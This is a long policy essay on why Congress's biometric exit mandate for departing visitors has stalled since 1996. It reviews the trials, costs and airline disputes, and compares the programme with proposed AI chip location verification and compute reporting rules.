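# Why legislated technical verification systems stall: biometric exit, AI chip tracking and compute reporting

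## What Congress ordered for departing visitors, and what is proposed for AI chips

An entry-exit system is a government's record of foreign visitors' arrivals and departures. The countries of Europe's Schengen Area have for many years sent travellers through passport control in both directions, according to *Immigration*, an overview for Congress's research service (Kolker, 2023). US officers inspected people coming in but generally let them leave unchecked. In 1996 Congress ordered an automated system that would also record departures, and in 2001 it told the agencies to focus on biometrics, which are measurements of the body such as fingerprints or facial images. Thirty years after the first order, the system works for arrivals but still has large gaps for departures.

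The order is a verification mandate, a law that requires a technical system for checking whether people or companies comply with a rule. Here the rule is that visitors must leave when their permitted stay ends. Two current ideas for regulating artificial intelligence have the same form. One would have the US government check where exported AI chips end up, and the other would have developers report very large uses of computing power. No published work appears to have compared either with the border programme, so the comparison is an argument by analogy, and its strength depends on how similar the cases are.

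### Matching arrivals to departures

When an officer admits a visitor until a certain date, the system opens an arrival record. When the visitor leaves, software matches that record with a departure record, usually from an airline's passenger list. If the date passes without a match, the visitor is a possible overstay, meaning a foreign national who was lawfully admitted for a fixed period and remains after it ends.

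The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Entry-Exit System* traces the idea of automated exit tracking to 1981, when a federal commission on immigration recommended it to verify that visitors had left. In the 1990s the Immigration and Naturalization Service (INS), the agency then in charge, still matched arrivals and departures from paper forms, according to Krouse and Wasem's *Immigration* (1998). Visitors filled in a two-part form, the I-94. The INS collected one part on arrival and the other on departure, and clerks keyed both into a database by hand. The agency assumed that a visitor had left if the two parts matched and was still in the country if they did not. The second assumption was weak because travellers leaving at the Mexican border were supposed to drop the form into a box, but nobody made them do it.

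Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the border agency of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), now matches arrivals with departures in a database, the Arrival and Departure Information System. Airlines and shipping companies must send it a list of everyone on board and face fines for errors. The database also takes in records of extended stays and changes of immigration status, because without them it would flag people who have permission to remain. CBP's *Entry/Exit Overstay Report* (2025) divides the remaining overstay cases into people who left late and people with no recorded departure, whom it labels "suspected in-country overstays". This second group includes both visitors who stayed and visitors who left without anyone recording it.

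In a hypothetical case, a Brazilian engineer flies to Houston on 1 March, and an officer admits her until 31 August. In June she drives across the bridge at Laredo into Mexico and flies home from Monterrey. She has left with two months to spare, but no airline has reported her departure, and Mexico has no agreement to share its entry records with the United States. On 1 September the database shows an arrival but no departure or extension, so the system adds her to the list of suspected in-country overstays. Screening software then ranks her case by rules set at Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the DHS agency that pursues overstays inside the country, and an analyst may spend time looking for her. Her record could stay open until her next visit, when CBP would log the new arrival and close the old one. Even then, as Kolker notes of such cases, CBP would not learn when she left.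 If she had driven to Canada instead, CBP would have received Canada's record of her entry and counted it as her exit.

It is hard to establish how many people are in the engineer's position. The best partial figure comes from *DHS Tracking of Visa Overstays is Hindered by Insufficient Technology* (2017), a report by the department's internal auditor, the Office of Inspector General (OIG). In fiscal year 2015, the ICE unit that investigates overstays received 971,305 leads. Automated checks removed 141,344 of them, about 15 percent, because the person had already left or had otherwise complied with the law. That figure includes only the cases that could be cleared by rechecking the databases. Inspector General Roth (2017) told senators that staff had spent considerable resources on thousands of further leads of the same kind, while facing a backlog of more than 1.2 million cases.

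Small recording failures can also distort the published totals, because nearly everyone leaves on time. For fiscal year 2024, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) expected 46.7 million departures among visitors who had arrived by air or sea, and it counted 482,954 suspected in-country overstays, about one percent. If the system missed one departure in every two hundred, that alone would produce some 233,000 false listings, close to half the reported number. The real rate of missed departures may be far lower. By February 2025 the count had fallen to 427,204, but CBP attributes the decline to people who left late or gained permanent residence, so the decline does not measure the recording error.

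### Why a name does not prove who boarded

The records in this match are mostly biographic data. The Department of Homeland Security's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens* (2025), the regulation that now governs the programme, defines biographic data as details such as name, date of birth and travel document number. Biometric data are physical characteristics, such as a fingerprint, face or iris, that can tie a record to one person.

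An airline's passenger list is biographic. An accurate list shows that someone boarded under a given name and passport number, but does not verify that person's identity. An ICE officer told DHS OIG auditors about a suspect whom the database listed as having left the country, but who had given his ticket to a relative and was still living in the United States. Other officers complained of similar false departures, some caused by airline mistakes, and said they had closed investigations of suspected criminals because of these records. ICE could not tell the auditors how often this happened.

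Airlines must check their passenger lists against the passports that passengers present. This catches wrong names but doesn't reliably catch an impostor who resembles the photograph in someone else's genuine passport. Biometric exit is meant to address this by confirming by face, fingerprint or iris that a particular foreign national has left the country. In CBP's chosen version, a camera at the departure gate photographs each traveler, and software compares the picture with photographs the government already holds of the people on that flight's passenger list.

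A camera at the gate would probably have exposed the borrowed ticket, but it would not have recorded the Brazilian engineer's exit, because she never went near a gate. An officer would have had to stop her on the Laredo bridge, and a passport scan would then have been enough to close her record. Her false listing therefore comes from a gap in coverage, while the suspect's false departure comes from a gap in identification, the only one of the two that more biometrics would fix. Congress took up the two problems at different times, which is easy to miss when the statutes appear in a single list.

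### The orders and their deadlines

Section 110 of the 1996 immigration act, which became law on 30 September, called for a record of every departure. In February 1997, according to Krouse and Wasem, the INS estimated that about five million people had been living in the country illegally in October 1996 and that 41 percent of them, some 2.1 million, had entered lawfully and overstayed. Congress returned to the subject repeatedly. The table follows Kolker's chronology, with exact dates from the statutes where they give them. The Visa Waiver Program, which appears twice, lets citizens of certain countries make short visits without a visa.

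| Date | Act | What Congress ordered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1996 | Illegal Immigration Reform and Immigrant Responsibility Act, section 110 | An automated record of every foreign national's departure, and a match with the arrival | 30 September 1998 |
| October 1998 | Two appropriations acts | The same system, without significant disruption to trade and traffic at land borders | 15 October 1998 for airports; 30 March 2001 for land and sea ports |
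| June 2000 | INS Data Management Improvement Act | A system to integrate the arrival and departure data already available | End of 2003 for airports and seaports; end of 2004 for the 50 busiest land ports; end of 2005 for all ports |
| October 2000 | Visa Waiver Permanent Program Act | Automated arrival and departure records for visa-waiver travellers by air and sea | October 2001 |
| October 2001 | USA PATRIOT Act, section 414 | A particular focus on biometric technology in building the system | None; "with all deliberate speed" |
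| May 2002 | Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act | An arrival and departure database using the PATRIOT Act's technology standard, with links between security databases | None for exit |
| December 2004 | Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act, section 7208 | Biometric exit data from everyone who must give biometrics on entry | A report on plans within 180 days; no completion date |
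| August 2007 | Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act, section 711 | Biometric exit for visa-waiver travellers leaving by air | August 2008 |
| September 2008 | DHS Appropriations Act, 2009 | A plan, a pilot and a report on biometric air exit | None; Congress withheld some funds until DHS complied |
| December 2015 | Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2016 | Up to $1 billion for biometric exit, from higher fees on two classes of work visa | Money available from fiscal year 2017 |

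Some of these deadlines were unrealistic from the start. The first of the 1998 acts became law on 15 October and moved the deadline to that same day. The second became law six days later and gave land and sea ports until 2001, but it left the airport deadline at 15 October, which had already passed.

The act of June 2000 set new dates but, more importantly, changed what section 110 required. The original section had told the Attorney General to "collect a record of departure for every alien". The replacement, which still stands in the U.S. Code as *Integrated entry and exit data system*, requires only a system that combines the arrival and departure data other laws already require or authorise. It does not let officials impose new documentary or data collection requirements on anyone. On a plain reading, section 110 no longer ordered anyone to create a departure record where none existed,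 as was generally the case at the Mexican border, so a department could comply with the 2000 act and still lose track of the engineer.

The earlier orders did not mention fingerprints or faces. Biometrics entered the exit programme after the attacks of 11 September 2001, partly because two of the nineteen hijackers had overstayed their visas, according to DHS OIG. The PATRIOT Act's wording is weaker than its reputation suggests. The passage urging full implementation "with all deliberate speed" is a "sense of Congress", a non-binding expression of opinion. The sentence on biometrics is an instruction, but only about where to "particularly focus" while developing the system. Congress created an unambiguous duty in December 2004, in a companion section of the U.S. Code that requires the system to collect biometric exit data from every category of person who must give biometrics on entry. It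 set no deadline for finishing, but asked the Secretary of Homeland Security to name the earliest date he thought possible.

The 2025 regulation from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) lists the 1996 act among the statutes that require a biometric system. Together the statutes do require one, but the 1996 act alone required only a record of departures. The delay is therefore thirty years if counted from the order to record departures, twenty-five from when Congress first pointed the agencies towards biometrics, and twenty-two from when it clearly required biometric exit. Only one group, visa-waiver travellers leaving by air, had a firm biometric deadline. DHS missed it, whether it fell in August 2008, as Kolker reports, or in 2009, as DHS OIG reports.

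### What works and what is missing

Biometric entry has been in full operation since December 2006, but for most of that time the rules exempted short-term Canadian visitors and Mexicans with border crossing cards. Kolker observes that these are the two largest groups of foreign visitors, so the exemptions covered a majority of the people coming in. The exemptions also applied on exit, because the 2004 duty covers only those who must give biometrics on arrival. The October 2025 regulation changed this by allowing DHS, from 26 December 2025, to photograph any foreign national entering or leaving the country.

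The government's records of departures are incomplete. Passenger lists provide biographic records of people leaving by air and sea, and an exchange of records with Canada covers the northern land border. By October 2024 that exchange had produced more than 195 million departure records, and U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) could match about 98 percent of the Canadian data to its own. Only the Mexican land border lacks a systematic biographic record, but about 45 percent of all entry inspections take place there, according to an undated estimate by the Bipartisan Policy Center. To collect biometric records, CBP works with airlines to photograph departing passengers at many airports, but as of October 2025 the Department of Homeland Security had not yet put biometric exit into regular operation at seaports or land crossings.

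Biometric exit is therefore "unimplemented" only in the sense that the government has not completed the system the statutes describe, which covers every kind of port. The word is inaccurate for airports and for the older, biographic order, which the government has largely carried out everywhere except along one border. An explanation of the delay has to account for these differences as well as its length.

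### Two proposals for AI

Both AI proposals would regulate AI through the chips and data centres it needs, an approach called compute governance. Developers train the most capable models on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. The processing this takes is usually called compute and is often counted in arithmetic operations. Compute governance is appealing because chips, unlike software, are physical, expensive and countable.

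The first proposal is to track chips after they leave the country. Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs them for AI chips, and since 2022 they have restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an article from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 such chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Export paperwork records where the buyer said the chips were going, much as an arrival record holds the date by which a visitor promised to leave, but neither record shows what happened next. Location verification means checking after export that a chip is where its licence or buyer says it is. An inspector can go and look,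 the company can attest to the location, or a server at a known place can send the chip a signal and time the reply, which puts an upper limit on how far away the chip can be. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would have the Secretary of Commerce require some form of location verification for exported chips, and BIS would presumably do the daily work. In mid-November 2026 it was one of three chip bills that senators were considering for the annual defence act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

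The second proposal, compute reporting, would require developers to tell a government about training runs or computing clusters above a set size. Governments want this information because the compute used to train a model roughly indicates what it will be able to do, and a developer can estimate that compute before training begins, when nobody can yet test the model. Officials would know which companies were building the most powerful systems and could ask about safety tests and security in time for the answers to matter. BIS would have run this scheme too. In September 2024 it proposed a rule requiring companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. In the European Union, developers notify the European Commission once a model passes a lower threshold. Compute reporting needs no device on the chip and no checkpoint, but it also gives the government no third-party record, like the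 airline's passenger list, to check against what the company has declared.

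## The view that the ports and the technology were not ready

One explanation for the delay is that American ports have no place for checking people who are leaving, and for years no technology could make up for that. DHS and CBP officials argued along these lines throughout the 2000s. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, was the exit programme's most persistent critic, but it accepted much of the argument as it applied to land borders.

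The best evidence for this view is how fast DHS finished the entry half of the system. In January 2004 it opened US-VISIT, a programme that took fingerprints and photographs from arriving visitors, at 115 airports and 14 seaports. By December 2006 the programme was also running at 154 of the 170 land ports, largely on the schedule Congress had set, as GAO testified in March 2007. DHS had meant to launch the exit half at the same time, at 80 airports and 14 seaports, but according to GAO it started at only one airport and one seaport. The same department was using the same fingerprint technology for both halves, but only arrivals already had inspection halls and officers.

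### Where an officer could stop a departing traveller

A passenger arriving from abroad has to walk through a CBP inspection area, where an officer already looks at her passport, so fingerprinting only lengthens an existing stop. A passenger flying out checks in with an airline, joins domestic passengers at a checkpoint run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), and later hands her boarding pass to an airline employee. No immigration officer needs to see her. Schengen airports already check passports on departure and can add a fingerprint reader to that check, whereas American airports have to find room for a new check. In January 2006, the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Visitor and Immigrant Status Indicator Technology (US-VISIT) Program* recorded fears that airports did not have enough space.

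The check-in desk and the security checkpoint have more space than the gate, but a visitor who gives her fingerprints there can still leave the terminal without flying. If she is connecting from another American city, she may not pass through either one at the airport where she leaves the country. Everyone in the queue at the gate is about to depart, but the free space there is mostly a jetway, and the checks have to be finished before the aircraft is due to leave.

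The Congressional Research Service noted that seaports also lacked the necessary infrastructure and that some had no full-time inspectors. But ships have passenger lists, and a cruise ship takes hours to board, so a minute per traveller should matter less than it does at an airport gate. DHS still left seaports for later. According to GAO, its plan in 2007 was to solve the problem at airports and then use the same solution at seaports.

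Land crossings are the hardest case because they have no passenger list and no boarding. A car arrives unannounced with several people in it, in traffic that may include lorries, buses, bicycles and pedestrians. Some of the occupants may be US citizens or exempt visitors, and an officer can identify them only by stopping the car and checking everyone's documents. The officer would then have to take fingerprints through the window or ask people to get out. Even on entry, where every car stops, US-VISIT took fingerprints only from people officers sent to a separate inspection area. DHS's *Collection of Alien Biometric Data Upon Exit From the United States* (2008) attributes this to the volume of traffic and the limits of the buildings.

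Most cars leaving the country by land don't stop at the border. San Ysidro, between San Diego and Tijuana, was the busiest land port. In December 2006 GAO counted 24 entry lanes there, each with a staffed booth, and six exit lanes with no booths or staff. The surrounding city leaves little room to expand on either side. Some 41.4 million people entered at San Ysidro in fiscal year 2005, about 113,500 a day. Suppose that as many left, that half of them walked, and that one officer in each lane needed ten seconds to check each person's document, which was TSA's own target at airport checkpoints. Checking the people in vehicles would then take 158 hours a day, more than the 144 hours that six lanes open around the clock provide, even without taking fingerprints.

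The US-VISIT office considered building exit facilities to match those for entry, but in January 2005 it called the idea "an infeasible alternative for numerous reasons", including staffing, construction and harm to trade. A 2003 estimate had put the cost of entry and exit facilities at land ports at about $3 billion. A government task force had found that 117 of the 166 land ports then operating were already short of space, with three-quarters or less of what they required.

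### Kiosks that most travellers ignored

Conditions were better at airports, where DHS ran trials from January 2004 to May 2007, eventually covering 12 airports and two seaports. Route Fifty's *DHS rolls out exit system pilots* (2004) lists airports as large as Atlanta and Chicago and as remote as Agana, on Guam.

DHS tried three arrangements, which GAO described in its March 2007 testimony. In one, travellers used a self-service kiosk that took a fingerprint and a photograph and printed an encoded receipt. In another, an attendant took both with a handheld device. In the third, travellers used the kiosk, and an attendant with a handheld "validator" then took a new fingerprint and photograph and compared them with the ones encoded in the receipt. This guarded against one person using the kiosk and another carrying the receipt to the plane.

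The devices worked, but most travellers did not use them. DHS evaluated the three arrangements at nine airports and two seaports, and GAO reported in February 2006 that compliance averaged 24 percent. Programme officials said they had reached the sample sizes needed for 95 percent confidence, so the low rate is unlikely to be due to chance.

This result gives little support to the view that the technology was not ready, because DHS had chosen not to enforce the requirement. Compliance was voluntary in practice, although DHS wrote in 2008 that the rules had required visitors leaving through a trial port to give their fingerprints or photographs, and that the law allowed it to make departure procedures a condition of a visitor's admission and status. DHS's own evaluation concluded that a national system would need some means of enforcement, such as refusing re-entry to people who had skipped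 the process. In early 2006 the programme's director told GAO that he planned to study the effect of such measures. In June 2007 GAO testified that an acting director had ruled out the study and that DHS had continued the trials anyway.

Some evidence suggests that enforcement would have made a large difference. Nextgov's *US-VISIT* (2006) reports that Jim Williams, then the director of US-VISIT, told a Senate hearing in January 2006 that work with Immigration and Customs Enforcement had raised compliance to nearly 90 percent. This was a passing remark that did not specify the ports, the dates or the number of travellers, so it deserves less weight than the measured 24 percent. If the figure is even roughly right, though, most of the shortfall came from the way DHS ran the trials.

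A defender of the agencies can reply that the airports lacked enforcement officers. Kiosks were attractive because they needed few staff, and adding an officer to make people use them removes that saving. I think this is a good reply, but if it is right, the obstacle was the number of officers the government was prepared to pay for, not the technology.

DHS reached a similar conclusion. According to Government Technology, the department's plan for 2007 said that the trials had shown the technology worked, and that fingerprints should be collected as part of the existing departure process. Officials considered moving the kiosks, or adding the step to airline check-in or the security checkpoint, so that travellers could not walk past it.

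### Fingerprints at the gate

Congress then told DHS to test two ways of doing this, one with CBP officers at the gate and one with airlines collecting the data. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2010), a review of the trials, found that no airline was willing to take part. But representatives of the airlines' trade association said nobody had asked the association to help design such a trial, according to FCW's *US-VISIT tests new approaches to exit system* (2009). DHS replaced the airline trial with one using TSA officers at a security checkpoint in Atlanta, alongside CBP's trial at gates in Detroit. Both ran from 28 May to 2 July 2009.

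The officers had two devices. One was a handheld scanner that read the passport and took fingerprints one at a time. The other was a small suitcase containing a laptop, a document reader and a glass plate that took four fingerprints at once. With either device, the traveller had to stop, hand over a document and press her fingers on a surface while an officer watched. If the document did not scan, the officer typed in the details. Facial recognition cameras require no such contact, which helps explain why CBP later preferred them.

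| | Detroit | Atlanta |
|---|---|---|
| Where officers worked | Gates of 91 selected international flights | Main security checkpoint |
| Passengers checked to find those covered | 27,111 | 476,168 |
| Passengers processed | 9,448 | 20,296 |
| Refusals | 0 | 1 |
| Time to collect data from one traveller | 49 seconds (handheld), 30 seconds (suitcase) | 68 seconds (handheld) |
| Average delay reported | None | 2 min 8 s for travellers covered, 17 s for everyone else |
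| Labour | 1,292 hours | 6,423 hours |

When an officer stood in the way and asked, only one person out of nearly 30,000 declined, in contrast to the earlier 24 percent. The figures are not quite comparable, since the 2009 count leaves out people the officers never reached, but they fit the idea that the main problem with the kiosks had been their placement.

The lack of a separate departure area also caused problems in Atlanta. TSA officers had to look at about 23 passengers for each one they processed, because the checkpoint served both domestic and international flights. Each visitor processed took 19 minutes of staff time, compared with eight in Detroit. The checkpoint also missed the 32 percent of travellers starting their journey in Atlanta who used other checkpoints, and all passengers changing planes there.

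Whether fingerprinting would delay a flight depends mainly on the number of officers. The average flight in the Detroit trial had about 300 passengers, of whom about 105 were covered, which makes it a fair model of a wide-body aircraft. Suppose boarding normally takes 40 minutes, passengers arrive in a steady stream, the officers share the work evenly and every scan succeeds. If *n* travellers need *t* minutes each and *c* officers do the work, then

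delay = (*n* × *t* ÷ *c*) − 40 minutes, or zero if the result is negative.

One officer with the handheld scanner needs 49 seconds per traveller, so 105 travellers take 86 minutes and the flight leaves 46 minutes late. The table shows the delay in minutes for this flight and for a harder one on which 240 of the 300 passengers are covered, as might happen when a foreign airline takes tourists home.

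| Travellers to fingerprint and device | 1 officer | 2 officers | 3 officers | 4 officers | 5 officers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105, handheld | 46 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 105, suitcase | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 240, handheld | 156 | 58 | 25 | 9 | 0 |
| 240, suitcase | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are lower limits, because real passengers arrive in bursts and some scans fail. CBP had four or five officers taking fingerprints at each gate and others sorting the queue. On these assumptions, they would have kept up with the average flight on either device, which is consistent with DHS's finding of no effect on boarding. Two airline gate agents doing the same job would have fallen far behind on the fuller flight.

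The finding of no delay is weaker than it looks, because CBP officers stopped collecting fingerprints whenever continuing would have made a flight late. GAO also found that DHS had not operationally tested about 30 percent of the relevant requirements and had set no performance standards in advance. Without such standards, officials had no clear basis for deciding whether the gate method was good enough.

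The trial gives some idea of the staff required. CBP used about 14 hours of labour per flight, and its 91 flights were 14.6 percent of the international departures from Detroit during the hours of the trial. Covering all of them at the same rate would have taken roughly 30 eight-hour shifts a day at Detroit alone. The true figure would probably be lower, because CBP had picked flights with many covered travellers. Even so, covering the other international airports as well would require a large new workforce, which supports the agencies' complaint about staffing.

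It doesn't support a claim that biometric exit by air was technically infeasible, and DHS was not making that claim at the time. In April 2008, DHS had proposed that airlines and shipping companies take the fingerprints and send them in within 24 hours of departure. Congress had asked for either a detailed schedule for exit or a certification that biometric exit was impossible within five years. GAO reviewed the department's spending plan and found that DHS had supplied neither. According to a notice about the 2009 trials that the American Immigration Lawyers Association passed on to its members (AILA, 2009), US-VISIT expected to start new exit procedures for air travellers within a year, but this did not happen. The airline proposal remained formally open until DHS withdrew it in *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2020).

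### Radio tags at the land border

At the land border the technology did fail, at least in the form DHS tried. The US-VISIT office ruled out a matching set of exit booths and chose radio tags instead, because it wanted to record departures without making anyone stop or slow down. Officers would give visitors an I-94 form containing a small tag, and a reader beside or above the road would send out a radio signal and pick up the tag's number from up to 30 feet away. A database would then link the number to the visitor.

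Contractors first drove vehicles past readers at a mock port in Virginia in the winter of 2004–05. Overhead readers picked up about 56 percent of the tags. The rate rose to about 70 percent when the contractors moved the readers to the sides of the road and had people hold their forms up to the window. GAO's 2006 report describes the week-long tests that DHS then ran at five real crossings.

The results on exit were very poor. At the Pacific Highway crossing in Blaine, Washington, the readers identified 14 percent of 166 vehicles, against a target of 70 percent. At the Thousand Islands Bridge in New York, they identified two of 50 vehicles, or 4 percent. The readers there hung from a gantry over the road, the position that had done worse in Virginia. Some readers also detected the same visitor more than once or failed to distinguish people entering from people leaving.

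At Nogales-Mariposa in Arizona, DHS put the readers for pedestrians on a rocky slope beside the port building, with no path between them and no signs. People walked around them or crossed the road. During one observation period, only 15 percent of departing pedestrians went between the readers. DHS later told GAO that it had built a proper exit walkway, but a CBP official at the port said the walkway was on the other side of the building.

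Bad placement contributed to the failure here too, but tests on vehicles coming back into the country suggest that better placement would not have been enough. Those vehicles had to stop, and observers noted which travellers had displayed their forms as DHS asked. At Nogales-Mariposa the readers detected 86 percent of the displayed forms and 51 percent of the others, so displaying the form helped a lot. At Nogales-DeConcini, a few miles away, they detected only 27 percent of the displayed forms. A system that could miss most cooperative travellers in stationary cars was not ready for moving ones. DHS ended the land trials in November 2006.

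GAO also objected that a tag identifies a form, not the person carrying it. As with the borrowed airline ticket, someone else could carry a tagged form out of the country, so the tags could never have met the 2004 biometric requirement. They might still have been useful, since a working tag would have closed the Brazilian engineer's record. By 2007 DHS had also begun talks with Canada about sharing entry records, which requires no exit lanes or readers. The shortage of space at land ports therefore explains the lack of fingerprints much better than it explains the lack of any departure record.

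For biometrics, the argument also depends on what the technology is expected to do. The US-VISIT office required any land system to keep traffic moving and add nothing to waiting times. Those conditions were reasonable and consistent with what Congress had asked for in 1998. But as GAO pointed out, none of the office's criteria dealt with identifying the person leaving. Fingerprint readers already worked on stationary travellers, but no one had a device that could identify several people in a moving car. In 2006, officials expected one within five to ten years.

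The following June, Robert Mocny, by then the director of US-VISIT, told a House subcommittee that biometric exit by land would be too complex for the time being, according to Government Executive's *Watchdog finds gaps in DHS visitor tracking program* (2007). He added that 91 percent of travellers from "countries of interest" entered by air. That is a reason to start with airports, although people who arrive by air can leave by road. Officials have waited longer than they expected for a suitable device, and in 2023, Kolker reported, CBP was still running trials of facial recognition for people leaving by land.

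The alternative, making the cars stop, would have required more lanes, booths and officers, and at some crossings a new site. US-VISIT officials told GAO that congressional staff had reacted negatively to the $3 billion estimate, and the officials did not pursue the option further. As of late 2006, DHS had never requested the construction money in its annual budget.

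## The view that the system cost more than anyone could show it was worth

At airports, where officers could have taken fingerprints, the dispute was largely about money. The Air Transport Association (ATA), which represented US carriers, told a House subcommittee in 2007 that it supported biometric exit, according to Breaking Travel News' *ATA concern at biometric planning*. But it objected to DHS's plan to have airlines collect the data. Other critics doubted that the checks were worth having, whoever paid for them.

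### The 2008 plan to make carriers pay

In April 2008, DHS proposed requiring large airlines and shipping companies to fingerprint departing foreign visitors. Carriers could choose where to take the prints, such as at check-in or the gate, but would risk fines for passengers they missed.

DHS estimated that the plan would cost $3.5 billion over ten years, including the cost of delays. Economists usually discount future costs because money due later is worth less than the same sum today. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the plan would have cost $3.1 billion, of which carriers would have paid about $2.7 billion. DHS valued the benefits at $936 million, partly because immigration officers would waste less time on people who had already left.

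By DHS's own figures, the plan cost more than three times the benefits the department could express in dollars. DHS did not estimate a dollar value for better security or for being able to admit more countries to the Visa Waiver Program. Those two benefits would have had to be worth about $2.2 billion over the decade for the plan to break even.

DHS also costed four alternatives. The totals below are for ten years, in 2008 dollars, before discounting.

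| Where travellers would give fingerprints | Who would run and pay for it | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Wherever the carrier chose (the proposal) | Carriers | $3.55 billion |
| Check-in counter only | Carriers | $6.40 billion |
| Security checkpoint | Government | $4.78 billion |
| Wherever the carrier chose | Government | $3.70 billion |
| Kiosks, with carriers refusing to board anyone who had skipped them | Government | $3.12 billion |

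Having government staff do the same work in the same places would have cost only 4 percent more, so the proposal mainly changed who paid. DHS also credited all five options with the same benefits, $1.09 billion before discounting, although it had written that fingerprints taken at check-in gave the lowest confidence that a traveller had left. Because the estimate did not vary with reliability, it is little help in judging what a more reliable check would be worth.

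The carriers' objections went beyond cost. The International Air Transport Association (IATA, 2008) argued that border control was a government responsibility and that counter staff could not replace trained officers. Airlines had spent four years moving passengers to online check-in and kiosks, and the plan would send many of them back to the counter. The ATA's president called the plan "purely and simply against the law", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Airlines and DHS at odds over 'exit' program*. DHS replied that existing law let it add to the information carriers must supply about their passengers. *Airlines oppose plan to fingerprint foreigners exiting U.S* (2008), a Washington Post story carried in The Honolulu Advertiser, reported that the embassies of 34 countries had also asked DHS to withdraw the plan.

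IATA put the cost to airlines at $12.3 billion over ten years, three and a half times DHS's figure. Travel Agent Central's *Industry Unites to Oppose DHS Exit Rules Mandate* reports that a coalition of twenty trade associations put it as high as $14 billion. Both sides had reasons to skew their estimates, but the Detroit trial of 2009 allows a rough check. Fingerprinting there took about eight minutes of staff time per traveller. IATA expected the plan to cover about 33 million passengers, apparently per year, which would take 4.4 million hours at the Detroit rate. CBP later valued an officer's time at $63.80 an hour, probably more than an airline clerk's. At that price, the labour would cost about $280 million a year.

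DHS had expected carriers to pay an average of $313 million a year after the first year, whereas IATA's total works out at $1.23 billion a year. For the total to reach IATA's figure, equipment, building work and late departures would have to cost more than three times as much as labour, so DHS's estimate looks closer to the truth.

Members of Congress sided with the airlines, which were struggling with high fuel prices. Nextgov's *Congress threatens to block rule to have airlines pay for foreign-exit system* (2008) describes a House hearing in July 2008. US-VISIT's director, Robert Mocny, argued that airlines had the most control over the points every passenger already goes through. The subcommittee's chair, Loretta Sanchez, answered that its members were "not interested in passing costs on to airlines" and warned that Congress might block the rule. Jane Harman, another member, asked why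 the government couldn't pay.

DHS never issued a final rule, and it withdrew the proposal in November 2020. Its *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2020) proposed voluntary partnerships with airlines and airports instead. The carriers' resistance is a good explanation for the failure of the 2008 plan but a weaker one for the delay as a whole, because the government could have done the work itself for nearly the same total cost.

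### Charging visitors or their employers

Kephart (2013), in *Kephart Testimony*, told the House Judiciary Committee that a relatively small fee on foreign nationals arriving by air or sea could cover the cost, probably without an appropriation. She drew on her earlier report for the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours lower immigration, which put the first-year cost at all airports and seaports at $400 million to $600 million. That is $10 to $15 for each of the 40 million visitors she counted. Her figure covers only one year, so it doesn't settle the argument between DHS and the airlines, but it suggests that the programme was affordable if somebody was willing to collect the fee.

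Two years later, in December 2015, Congress raised fees on a much narrower group, employers that rely heavily on H-1B visas for skilled workers or L-1 visas for staff a company transfers from abroad. An employer with more than 50 employees, at least half of them on these visas, pays $4,000 for an H-1B worker or $4,500 for an L-1 worker. The law allowed up to $1 billion of this money to go to biometric entry and exit, and the fees now run through fiscal year 2027.

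The fees raised $158 million in 2016, well below the Congressional Budget Office's forecast of $380 million, according to Biometric Update's *DHS reinterprets foreign worker fees to fund biometric border system*. DHS said that collections had continued to fall short of forecasts and of what it needed to maintain and expand the programme.

Part of the reason was that DHS read the law as applying the fee when an employer first sponsored a worker or when a worker changed employers, but not when an employer extended a worker's stay. A rule issued in August 2026 applies the fee to extensions too, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS increases biometric fees for large H-1B and L-1 employers* (2026). It took effect on 9 September 2026, less than 13 months before the fees are due to expire. The design was also fragile because the revenue depends on the hiring decisions of a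 small number of companies, not on how many travellers CBP has to photograph.

### What a photograph adds to a passenger list

A stronger argument for the sceptics is that airlines' passenger lists already gave airports a cheaper substitute. At one point carriers' compliance with the duty to submit them was 96 percent, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Biometric Exit Programs Show Need for New Strategy to Reduce Visa Overstays*. Even in its 2008 proposal, DHS acknowledged it could match the "vast majority" of international visitors' arrivals and departures using biographic data.

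David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, used this point to argue that biometric exit would have very limited benefits. He noted that airline data had already let DHS work out that about 1 percent of air and sea visitors overstayed, according to Biometric Update's *Cato Institute calls biometric exit program a big waste of money*. He did see value in biometric entry, which makes visa fraud harder. The Bipartisan Policy Center thought the potential of biometric exit fully justified pursuing it, but expected it to help enforcement less than people commonly believed.

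The system should be judged by what the photograph changes once the passenger list is in the database. That depends on what has happened at the airport.

| Event | What the passenger list shows | What a gate photograph can add |
|---|---|---|
| A visitor leaves on time under the right name | A correct departure | Confirmation |
| A visitor leaves late under the right name | A correct departure and an overstay | Confirmation |
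| A visitor leaves, but the airline has mistyped her name | Possibly no departure | A link to her arrival record |
| A relative travels on a visitor's ticket | A false departure | Exposure of the impostor |
| Someone who entered the country illegally flies out | A departure with no arrival | A link to earlier photographs, if the government has any |

Most travellers leave under the right name, so checking their biometrics adds little. The case for biometrics rests on mistyped names, borrowed tickets and people who entered illegally. Nobody has published a good count of the first two, and ICE could not give auditors a count of false departures.

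CBP's published results need careful reading for the same reason. DHS's *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025) reports that facial comparison at exit helped identify more than 444,552 visa overstays and 12,669 people who had entered without inspection. Passenger lists would have shown most of the overstayers leaving late anyway, since people photographed at a departure gate are already on one. The 12,669 are better evidence of added value, because officials could not have determined from a passenger list alone whether someone with no arrival record had entered illegally or the system had missed their arrival.

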